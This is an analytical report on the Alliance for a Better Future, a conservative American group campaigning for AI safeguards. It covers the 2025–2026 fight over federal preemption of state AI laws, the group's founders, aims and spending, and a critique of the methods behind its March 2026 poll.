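# The Alliance for a Better Future and its campaign for AI safeguards

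## The American dispute over who regulates AI, up to March 2026

The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative American advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, meaning legal or technical limits on what AI products may do. It launched on 23 March 2026, about ten months into an argument that had divided the Republican Party over whether the states may write their own rules for AI or only Congress may.

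### State law, federal law and political money

American states make their own laws on many subjects, including consumer protection and child safety, while Congress makes laws for the whole country. The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides state law when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption.

Federal law can preempt state law in two ways, according to *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. In implied preemption, courts infer that Congress meant to displace state law, either because federal rules already fill the field or because the state law obstructs a federal aim. Congress may also add a "savings clause" listing the state laws that survive. The effect of a federal AI statute would therefore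 depend on its wording. It could cancel every state law on AI, only those that unduly burden developers, or all except those for children. Politicians proposed versions of all three between May 2025 and March 2026.

Preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules with federal ones, is routine in banking, air travel and medicines. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service noted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) that Congress had enacted no law giving any agency broad authority over AI. Supporters of preemption argue that fifty different sets of rules slow American companies in a race with China. Opponents answer that the states have passed protections while Congress has not, so overriding state protections before Congress passes its own would leave people with little or no protection.

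A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and generally need not name its donors publicly. The AI industry's best-known super PAC is Leading the Future, a $100 million effort backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that the attack boosted Bores's campaign. The super PAC also has a nonprofit arm, which ran advertisements urging policymakers to pass AI standards under which American companies could win.

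### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's "one big, beautiful bill", a package of tax and immigration measures. The Washington Examiner quoted the wording in *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*: "No State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Because the ban covered enforcement, it would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones. The House passed the package 215 to 214. This was a party-line vote on the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium.

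Senators then rewrote the provision several times. Under a version of 5 June, states could still regulate AI but risked losing their share of $500 million in new federal broadband money if they did, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Democrats on the Commerce Committee warned that later wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. In the last days before the vote, Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and recording artists. Critics objected that states could still lose the power to enforce such laws if the laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out, citing problems with the language, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in a motion to strike the provision.

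The Senate approved that motion by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium. The margin overstates how settled the matter was, though opponents of preemption have cited it ever since. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported that Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive.

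The breadth of the opposition is clearer outside the Senate. In *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation as opponents of the moratorium. Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to the Bloomberg Government report *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A small group of conservative policy specialists on the messaging app Signal also campaigned against the moratorium, and the alliance later grew out of this group, as Littlejohn recounts in *Fighting for a Better Future*.

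Trump reopened the question in November, when he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", a statement quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's commentary on the later bills (WLF, 2026). Sacks led a late push to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Congress treats that bill as legislation it must pass. In a letter of 26 November, the signatories told the leaders of both parties that they strongly opposed the idea (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, also defended the states' right to regulate AI. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said Republicans were still looking for another, as Bloomberg Government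 reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

### The executive order of December 2025

According to The Spokesman-Review, the House passed the defence bill without preemption on Wednesday, 10 December, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws the next day. The Federal Register printed the order as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the order, state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that start-ups in particular struggle to follow. The order also objects that some state laws, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, may push AI models towards false answers, and that some reach beyond the borders of the states that passed them.

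A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) that Trump's order lacked the force of law and that state laws would probably stay in effect even while the government challenged them. Trump could still pressure states. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to sue states over their AI laws. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list were to lose access to part of their federal broadband money. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray wrote in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) that the administration's likely legal theories could meet significant obstacles in court.

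Trump also instructed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law for Congress. The order said their draft should not propose preempting "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, a promise that both sides later fought over. It limits only what the two advisers could recommend to Congress, though many readers took it as a general exemption for child safety laws. The order's sections on lawsuits, the list of onerous laws and broadband money contain no such exception.

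### The split on the right

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in his first term, told Mitchell in January 2026 that AI regulation was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". Free-market conservatives, technology investors and the White House's advisers were on one side. Sacks is an investor himself, and his deputy on AI policy, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

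The other side was a looser grouping. Populists such as Bannon worried about jobs, and pro-family organisations such as the Institute for Family Studies worried about children. A third camp, concerned with national security, objected to selling advanced chips to China. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida both criticised the December order. The Washington Examiner article *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI* treated DeSantis's break with Trump as the clearest sign of the rift.

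The size of each camp is uncertain. Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur who helped design the alliance, put the critics at "80% plus" of Trump's base, but he cited no survey and had a stake in the answer. The two camps also did not divide cleanly over preemption. Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium, was by January promoting a single federal rulebook for AI that included protections for children and creators. She said Trump had asked her to introduce it, and Estes thought everyone in the coalition except the big technology donors could support it.

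### Utah and Florida

The first open clash came in Utah, over a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for protecting the public from catastrophes and children from harmful chatbots, and to report safety incidents to the state. It would also have barred them from punishing whistleblowers. Developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A House committee backed the bill unanimously.

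On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no reasons. A source told Axios that officials had already spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without proposing any changes (*White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*, 2026). The bill never reached a vote on the House floor, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists it as not passed on 6 March. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, objected to the interference. He said he would get involved if companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state" (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

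The White House's opposition to HB 286 does not show that it opposed every child-safety bill in Utah. HB 286 combined rules on children with rules on catastrophic risk, and its Senate sponsor said that the administration had raised national security, though he did not explain how. Fiefia's second bill that session dealt only with companion chatbots, which are built to simulate friendship or romance. Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that it was still advancing in late February, and the House Speaker promised to move it forward "for sure".

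In Florida the evidence of White House influence is thinner. DeSantis wanted an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", SB 482. According to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill would have required children to have a parent's consent to open a companion chatbot account, and chatbots to remind users at least hourly that they were not talking to a human. The Senate passed it 35 to 2, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). The House Speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to take it up, and it died in the House.

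Unnamed sources told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the White House had urged Perez and his staff to oppose the bill. A White House official replied that the administration supported AI rules protecting minors and called any reporting to the contrary "fatally flawed". Another source, close to the Florida House leadership, said that Perez had opposed the bill before hearing from Washington. That account fits his explanation to reporters, carried by WLRN (2026), that "the federal government should take care of AI". The White House may well have lobbied him, but he seems to have needed little persuasion. The free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance later praised him in *Profile in Courage* (2026) for stopping a bill it considered broad and vague.

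On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to the law firm Mintz in *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Axios reported in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the White House wanted states to hold off in almost all cases until Congress had passed a federal framework. The Institute for Family Studies argued in *The White House is wrong* (2026) that the Utah memo broke the promise about child safety in the December order. The order's text only partly supports that charge, since the promise covered only the coming proposal to Congress. But Sacks had also given public assurances about laws protecting children, and conservatives who had relied on them had some reason to feel misled.

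### The White House framework of 20 March 2026

The proposal, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared on 20 March. It is a short list of recommendations and changes no law unless Congress acts. Its section on children asks Congress to give parents tools to manage their children's privacy settings, screen time and accounts. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and check users' ages by some "commercially reasonable" method, such as asking a parent to confirm them. The same section warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

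The framework would have Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models.

The framework departs from the December order in its treatment of children's laws. Trump had told his advisers to leave alone state AI laws on child safety. The framework instead protects "generally applicable" state laws on children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, that apply to everyone whatever tools they use. Florida's parental-consent rule applied only to chatbots, so on an ordinary reading it would fall outside this protection and survive only if it did not count as an undue burden, a term the framework does not define. Utah's HB 286 would have been at greater risk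 because its duties fell on developers and covered how they assess and release their models, although Fiefia insisted that his bill did not touch development. However, the framework also lists "particular laws to protect children" among the general laws that states may keep enforcing, which leaves some room for a more lenient reading.

Bloomberg Government's headline, *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026), indicated that Congress was sceptical from the start. The alliance launched three days later, on Monday. Axios's report on the launch, *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, called the White House framework "light-touch" and said it was unlikely to satisfy people who wanted strong rules for AI and online safety.

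## Founders, member organisations, aims and money

### From a Signal group to a public launch

Brad Littlejohn, one of the alliance's founders, works at American Compass, a conservative think tank concerned mainly with economic policy. The fullest account of how the alliance began is one he wrote for his newsletter about two weeks after the launch. He describes conservative AI policy as a field that barely existed until recently and now has room for "at least a couple dozen" people. A sizable share of them came together in the Signal group that fought the 2025 moratorium. He claims the group played a "non-trivial role" in the Senate vote of 1 July, as part of a coalition that crossed party lines. That modest claim seems fair, since the governors and attorneys general who opposed the moratorium surely carried more weight with senators than a chat group did.

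The group stayed in touch over the summer and added allies. In early September 2025 its members met, under the working name "Conservative AI Policy Coalition", to prepare for the next attempt at preemption. In Washington, they planned to get conservative technology specialists and pro-family campaigners to agree on a statement of principles. Its message would be "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress could override state AI laws only to the extent that it passed strong protections of its own. In the states, they planned to push for new laws, such as ones to keep children away from companion chatbots, without waiting for Congress.

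The slogan allows for a federal law that overrides state laws, provided that law offers enough in return. The founders were therefore never defending states' rights for their own sake, which helps explain why the alliance later praised a White House plan that included preemption.

Littlejohn and his allies soon decided that they needed something sturdier than a Signal group. They approached Tim Estes, already prominent in the campaign for children's online safety, and together they designed an organisation that could draw on the people and influence of existing social conservative institutions. Estes was already active in these circles. *The right's looming war over AI*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, describes a conference session on technology and the family at which he spoke alongside Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's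 AI Action Plan. The magazine's reporter found the discussion more nuanced than others at the event, though still wary of AI.

Several months of preparation followed before the launch. Littlejohn mentions "public policy work" in those months but gives no examples, so it is unclear from his account whether the founders took part in the fights over the defence bill, Utah's HB 286 or Florida's SB 482.

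The Alliance for Better Future's launch release, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), gives a slightly different account of the group's origins from Littlejohn's. It traces the group to earlier fights over child safety online and doesn't mention the moratorium. Both accounts can be true, since many of the same people took part in both campaigns. Littlejohn, writing for readers who follow policy, begins with who may regulate AI, while the release, written for the press and the public, begins with children.

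### The three leaders

Janet Kelly, the chief executive, came to the alliance from government, where she had recently been Virginia's Secretary of Health and Human Resources under Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican. The release also describes her as a "political operative" and a child welfare advocate. She does most of the alliance's public speaking. A week after the launch, she told Fox News that the group wanted "great AI with American values, not just Silicon Valley values" (Macias, 2026, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*).

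Estes, the chairman, founded AngelQ, which Mitchell said in January "seeks to use AI to make the internet safer for kids". In the release, the alliance introduces him as a father, a "tech entrepreneur" and an "AI CEO" but does not name his company.

Estes therefore has a possible commercial interest in the rules he campaigns for, though whether he would gain depends on how legislators wrote them. If a law made general-purpose chatbots check their users' ages, or made their developers pay when a chatbot harmed a child, AngelQ's much larger competitors would face new costs, and some parents might move to a product built for children. But because AngelQ makes AI for children, many of the same rules would presumably apply to it too, and a small company usually finds compliance harder than Google or OpenAI does. A law that kept minors off chatbots altogether could also shrink AngelQ's market.

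The release calls for limits on AI companies and quotes the founder of one in support, so it should have named his company. None of this shows that the business shaped his views. He may well have started it because he already held them.

After the launch, Littlejohn returned to his job at American Compass, which he credits with generous support for his work on the project. He also became chair of the alliance's policy council, but he has no executive post.

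### The policy council and the Heritage Foundation

The policy council advises the alliance. Littlejohn calls it "a virtual who's who" of leaders in conservative technology policy and expects its members to develop the alliance's programme together. In the launch release, the alliance says the members represent nine organisations but does not explain how the council reaches decisions or whether a seat commits an organisation to the alliance's positions.

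A statement by a council member's organisation is therefore not necessarily the alliance's own position. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, gives an example from early April. Kelly told her that the alliance wanted Congress to include Senator Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, whose full title refers to age verification and "responsible dialogue", in any federal AI law. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, which the alliance lists on its council, wanted two other bills. These were the SCREEN Act, which would require age checks on websites with adult content, and the App Store Accountability Act, which would require them in app stores. The four bills are compatible, but Mitchell reports only the first two as requests by the alliance.

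Four organisations appear on the council both in the release and in the corrected launch story by Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*:

- the Family Policy Alliance, which works with a network of conservative groups in the states
- the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse
- the Institute for Family Studies, a research group on marriage and family life
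- the American Principles Project, a socially conservative advocacy group

The evidence is firmest for the two organisations that have publicised their connection to the Alliance for a Better Future themselves. The Institute for Family Studies published the launch release on its website, and the Family Policy Alliance announced a partnership. American Compass has a link through Littlejohn, but he does not make clear whether it is one of the nine organisations. At least three of the nine are not named in the release or the launch coverage.

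Sources disagree on whether the Heritage Foundation, among the best-known conservative think tanks in Washington, is part of the Alliance. The Alliance's release listed Heritage among the organisations with a representative on the council. Axios listed it among the groups in the coalition on the day of the launch, and Macias said a week later that it was on the council. However, The Daily Signal removed Heritage from its launch story and added an editor's note: "Heritage is not part of the Alliance."

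The three reports that include Heritage corroborate one another less than they appear to. Axios drew on the release, and the Fox News description of the council follows it closely, so both outlets may only have repeated the alliance's announcement. The Daily Signal's note gives no reason for the correction and names nobody who asked for it. The corrected story still gives the number of organisations as nine, so it is unclear whether that number ever included Heritage.

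Heritage's membership is unconfirmed, so it would be wrong to count its support as part of the alliance's strength. It shared much of the alliance's outlook. It had opposed the 2025 moratorium, and its technology specialist Daniel Cochrane told Mitchell in January that the AI dispute was fundamentally about "what it means to flourish as a human being". But many organisations opposed the moratorium without joining the alliance.

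### The partnership with the Family Policy Alliance

The clearest statement of what a member organisation expects from the arrangement came four days after the launch. On 27 March DeRoche (2026), in *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids*, told supporters that the two groups were jointly preparing "resources, policy frameworks, and advocacy tools". These are for the Family Policy Councils, the state-level groups with which the Family Policy Alliance works. (They have nothing to do with the alliance's own policy council, despite the similar name.)

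This connection was probably valuable to the alliance, which had just launched and had promised to fight in state capitals as well as in Washington. State groups already know their legislators and can take up a model bill quickly. But DeRoche did not name any bill or state, or say who would pay for the work, so the announcement is evidence of a plan more than of results.

DeRoche also warned that AI was exposing adolescents to content about "gender confusion" as well as self-harm and suicide, and promised to approach the subject in a "God-fearing, pro-family way". The alliance's release does not mention gender or religion. It is addressed to parents and voters in general, and its central examples are chatbots and suicide. The release does not show whether the alliance disagrees with DeRoche on gender or merely thinks the subject would narrow its audience.

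### Three policy pillars

Littlejohn sets out the alliance's programme under three headings, which he calls pillars. They describe aims and leave the rules to the policy council.

**Protecting the American Family** starts from the charge that companies design too much of today's AI to "hack the human person for easy profit". The alliance believes such products pull families apart and keep young people from forming real relationships or gaining real competence. It wants to make technology companies accountable to the families they affect and to give parents control. It also asks companies to design classroom technology to educate pupils rather than to hold their attention.

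The second pillar, **Workforce & Economic Impact**, is based on property and contract. The alliance complains that workers and creators have to train their own replacements, while technology companies push the costs of their ambitions onto the communities least able to afford them. It wants incentives for AI that adds to human labour and skill. Conservatives who distrust regulation might accept this argument more easily than a complaint about inequality, since conservatives have long defended secure property.

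**American AI the American Way** is the broadest of the three. It covers rivalry with foreign powers, the influence of "globetrotting billionaires" on national security, and who governs AI at home. For domestic governance, the alliance favours "federalism and subsidiarity". Federalism is the division of power between the states and the national government. Subsidiarity, an idea with roots in Catholic social teaching, is the principle that the smallest or most local body able to handle a matter should handle it. Together, they favour leaving much to the states and to parents, but they do not rule out a federal law. Under this pillar, the alliance also calls for defending the country's "digital borders", which only the national government could plausibly do.

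An argument about what regulation is for underlies all three pillars. Littlejohn objects to asking whether someone is for or against innovation. Drawing on an essay he had written for The New Atlantis, he compares technology to a river and the government to the army engineers who manage it. The engineers cannot stop the water, but they can close off some channels and let it cut a safer path to the sea. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all regulation amounts to a ban, but it helps less with the harder problem of deciding which channels to close. Engineers can usually see where a river floods, whereas legislators writing rules for AI often have to act on early and incomplete evidence, and a badly chosen rule also does harm.

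### Kelly's op-ed of September 2026

Less than six months after the launch, Kelly restated the alliance's case in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *AI that works for Americans* (2026). She argues that American AI has to earn the public's trust, which requires guardrails like those in aviation, medicine and trucking. She also argues that it has to beat its competitors everywhere in the world.

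In September, Kelly blamed "a wave of doomerism" for convincing many Americans that the only responsible choices are to stop the technology, hand it over entirely to Washington or wait for Europe to write the rules. "Doomerism" is a dismissive word for the belief that AI is heading for disaster, and she did not say whom she had in mind. Her complaint is slightly at odds with the alliance's own launch video. In the excerpt in the March release, the narrator warns that if AI runs wild the future becomes "a sea of grieving families, suicide notes, online predators". The two positions are logically compatible, because the video also argued for a better kind of AI and never for stopping it, but the alliance was still trying to alarm people about AI.

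The alliance also changed how it talked about China. At the launch, it mainly saw China as an argument it had to answer. Estes wanted America to win the race, but said in the release that it "cannot beat China by copying China's values". Littlejohn, recalling the fight over the moratorium, mocked the industry's line: "After all, we didn't want China to win, did we?" Kelly still wants guardrails, but her paragraph on China seriously makes much the same argument as the industry. She writes that if America hesitates, its enemies will control the most important technology in history.

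Kelly's tone towards the White House in September was friendly. She wrote that Trump "understands the stakes" and that his administration brings "the right instincts" to an executive order on AI and national security that it was then preparing. The alliance's launch release had not mentioned Trump. In April, Kelly had told Mitchell that the White House framework was "an excellent start" and that its age verification measures pleased her. Her praise was notable because Axios had expected the framework to disappoint advocates of strong rules. The alliance has an obvious reason to be polite to a Republican president whose signature it needs, so her politeness alone is weak evidence of what the group would accept in a final bill.

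Kelly newly promises to protect the elderly as well as children, and to address scams and the privacy of financial information as well as sexualised chats and "suicide coaching". She also wants AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision, "kept on a leash" so that none can do damage before anyone notices. She does not oppose agents as such, and looks forward to one that handles home repairs, meal plans and errands for busy parents. But she does not define "kept on a leash". It could mean that a person must approve each purchase, that the company must be able to shut the agent down, or only that someone keeps a record. These requirements would place very different burdens on developers.

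Other earlier themes are missing from the op-ed. It contains nothing about state laws or preemption, although Kelly asks early on who should do the governing. It also leaves out creators, who appear throughout the March release, and any demand that companies pay for the harm they cause. A newspaper column has little room, so these omissions don't show that the Alliance has abandoned those policies.

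Much of the programme has not changed. Children's safety still comes first among the specific protections, and Kelly still thinks that the people who stand to profit soonest from AI should not write its rules. Work is also still a theme, and she calls for "a hard commitment" that AI will create work instead of erasing it, but doesn't specify who would make the commitment or how anyone would enforce it. Kelly also looks forward to AI that developers build "from the first line of code to keep children safe". That fairly describes the market in which Estes's company, AngelQ, operates, though Kelly does not mention the company.

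### Budget, lobbying and election spending

At its launch, the alliance said it intended to spend "at least eight figures", or $10 million or more, in 2026. It said the money would support its work in Washington and the state capitals, along with targeted advertising and public education. The campaigns would feature parents, creators and workers and draw attention to "harmful decisions of tech executives". This stated intention does not show how much the alliance had raised, and the alliance did not divide the sum between lobbying and advertising. The $10 million minimum was a tenth of the sum behind Leading the Future.

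Mitchell reported that the alliance had held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill by 6 April, two weeks after its launch. Kelly conceded that the technology companies "have more lobbyists" but claimed that her side had "leverage". She was confident of public support and thought the jury verdicts against Meta in late March would embolden bereaved parents to press for new laws.

By the midterm elections in November the alliance was also spending on Senate candidates, which its launch release had not mentioned. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, records its support for Republicans in four races. It spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for the incumbent Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa. It also bought an advertisement in Kansas, where White puts AI spending for Roger Marshall at $81,000. The total comes to about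 $2 million, or a fifth of the minimum budget. It could be higher, because White does not go through the safe seats individually, as he does the competitive races.

All four candidates lost, but that is poor evidence about the alliance's message because Republicans were losing in many places that year. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, notes that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and warns that, in other groups' results, the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. White does not explain why the alliance chose these four or say whether any had made promises about AI safeguards.

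The Kansas advertisement is the most surprising item. As White describes it, it promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate the technology "for their benefit". A voter who saw it would probably have concluded that AI is good and that regulation is something to fear from Democrats, which is nearly the opposite of the impression left by the launch video. A sympathetic reader could still find the alliance's usual view in the advertisement, since the alliance has always cared about who writes the rules and, as a conservative group, would naturally prefer conservatives to write them. White gives only a one-sentence description, and the full advertisement may have mentioned safeguards. If it didn't, it goes further in the direction of Kelly's op-ed than the op-ed itself does.

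Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, goes further in her guide to AI politics, which calls the alliance "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of the Leading the Future network. The Kansas advertisement makes the "pro-AI" label understandable. The claimed tie to Leading the Future is much harder to accept, partly because it conflicts with the alliance's stated purpose. Kelly attacked technology companies at the launch for pouring "hundreds of millions of dollars" into politics to win "regulatory and legal amnesty", and Mitchell named Leading the Future as an example of what the alliance hoped to counter. Groups can change sides, and backing the same party's candidates is a reason to look for a connection. But the guide cites no source for one, though it links to sources for most of its claims about the network's donors and results, and White reports no such connection.

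### Legal form and donors

Donor records would help settle the question, but little public information is available. The alliance's legal form determines whether it has to name its donors. It calls itself an "advocacy organization", and Mitchell calls it a "nonprofit", but neither term identifies its legal form. White discusses its election spending alongside that of super PACs without stating whether the alliance is one.

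The alliance named no donors in its launch release, and the launch reports by Axios, Fox News and The Daily Signal identified none. Gage names large donors to Leading the Future and to Public First, a rival network that favours binding rules for AI developers, but none to the alliance. The only backing a founder has described is American Compass's support for Littlejohn's work, and he does not say the think tank gave money to the alliance itself. The alliance's silence about its donors is awkward because it has made the other side's money a central part of its case, though such silence is common among American advocacy groups and is no sign of wrongdoing.

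Other conservative groups that favour AI regulation have faced questions about their funding. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that one of them, Humans First, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who finances that foundation, belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members are prominent in debates about AI risk. Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First, denied taking any money from Moskovitz. The article does not mention the Alliance for a Better Future, so it is not evidence of who funds the alliance.

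## The March 2026 poll and what it shows

The alliance has fewer lobbyists than the technology companies, as Kelly conceded in April, so its case to politicians depends largely on public opinion. It launched with a poll that it said showed that siding with "Big Tech over families" was "politically toxic". OnMessage Public Strategies, a Republican polling firm, ran the poll from 5 to 9 March 2026, according to Mitchell, about two weeks before the launch. The respondents were likely voters.

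### The published figures

The Alliance for a Better Future gave seven results in its launch release.

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Concern about the development of AI | 83% concerned |
| Safeguards at AI companies to protect consumers and children, or no restrictions | 81% to 10% for safeguards |
| A candidate who supports AI innovation but wants safeguards for the public, especially minors, or one who says America cannot restrict AI because China would get ahead | 77% to 13% for the first candidate |
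| A ban on chatbots discussing methods of suicide with users | 88% agree |
| Government action to make companies liable when their AI gives inaccurate or dangerous information that leads to harm | 88% agree |
| Liability for AI companies and their leaders if a court finds their technology responsible for a child's suicide | 87% agree |
| "Billionaires are buying off politicians" to say that AI can't be restricted | 86% agree |

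The alliance did not give the sample size, margin of error, full questions or question order, or say how OnMessage reached people. Neither Axios nor Mitchell supplied these details when reporting the launch. None of the published results concerns jobs or the preemption of state laws, although both are central to the alliance's programme.

Without the question order, it is hard to know what voters had in mind when they answered. Someone who has just heard about chatbots discussing suicide will probably be more willing to support safeguards. The recruitment method is also missing, which matters because some pollsters use opt-in panels that anyone can join online. Roser (2026) left such polls out of a comparison for Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, because they can produce badly biased results. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans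 under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

The alliance also called its survey "the broadest national polling to date". Nobody can check that claim without knowing how many people OnMessage interviewed or how many questions it asked.

### How much chance could explain

The missing sample size turns out to matter least. Suppose OnMessage interviewed 1,000 people, as NBC News (2026) did for a survey of registered voters that finished two days before OnMessage began. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

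1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.81 and *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If OnMessage repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.4 points of the true share.

The 71-point lead (81 minus 10) has a wider margin, because a voter who switches sides lowers one share and raises the other. Writing the two shares as *p₁* and *p₂*, the formula becomes:

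1.96 × √((*p₁* + *p₂* − (*p₁* − *p₂*)²) / *n*)

That gives about 3.9 points. The same calculation gives about 4.3 points for the 64-point lead in the candidate question.

Real margins are usually larger, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a margin of 3.5 points for its 1,330 respondents, compared with 2.7 for a simple random sample of that size. Weighting and sample design multiplied the variance by 1.68, a figure called the design effect, and the margin grows by the square root of that number. With the same design effect, OnMessage's margins would rise to about 3.2 points for the 81% and 5.1 for the lead.

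Even with a sample of only 100 people, the margin of error on the 71-point lead would be about 12 points, so chance cannot explain the result. But the margin of error covers only random sampling error, and a larger sample would not reduce any bias from a leading question.

### One-sided choices

In the safeguards question, voters chose between companies having safeguards and companies operating "without restrictions". Few people in the dispute defend the second position. Even the White House framework would require some AI services to check users' ages, and Leading the Future's nonprofit arm has advertised in favour of federal AI standards. Voters who thought the White House plan went far enough and voters who wanted something much stricter would both have chosen safeguards, so the 81% figure cannot show which view is more common.

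The candidate question has a similar fault. The first candidate supports innovation and also wants to protect minors, while the second rejects all restrictions and has only one argument, about China. Hardly any real candidate would accept the second description. A fairer question might have given the second candidate the argument that existing consumer law already covers most harms, or that badly written rules would help the largest companies.

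Fox News asked a somewhat more balanced question in December 2025. About 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development of AI to manage its risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). This question wasn't neutral either, because "careful" is an attractive word. But the result was about as lopsided as OnMessage's even though the question didn't mention children, which suggests that the preference for caution over racing China doesn't depend on mentioning them.

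### Statements that invite agreement

The four figures between 86% and 88% come from statements that voters could agree with. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described an experiment on this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals. Jon Krosnick and Presser reviewed many such experiments in the *Handbook of Survey Research* (2010) and put the average effect at about 10 percentage points.

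Subtracting 10 points from OnMessage's 88% leaves 78%, and subtracting the 14 points found in the crime experiment leaves 74%. These corrections are rough because the effect varies with the subject and is probably smaller where people already hold firm views, as many do about suicide. Acquiescence alone would not turn these majorities into minorities, but it does make the exact figures unreliable and the small differences between them meaningless.

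A high level of agreement can settle little, since a poll from the other side found it too. *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, reported that 81% of voters were concerned that officials might abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism. That figure could support an argument against regulation as easily as OnMessage's 81% supports one for safeguards, and many voters would presumably give both answers.

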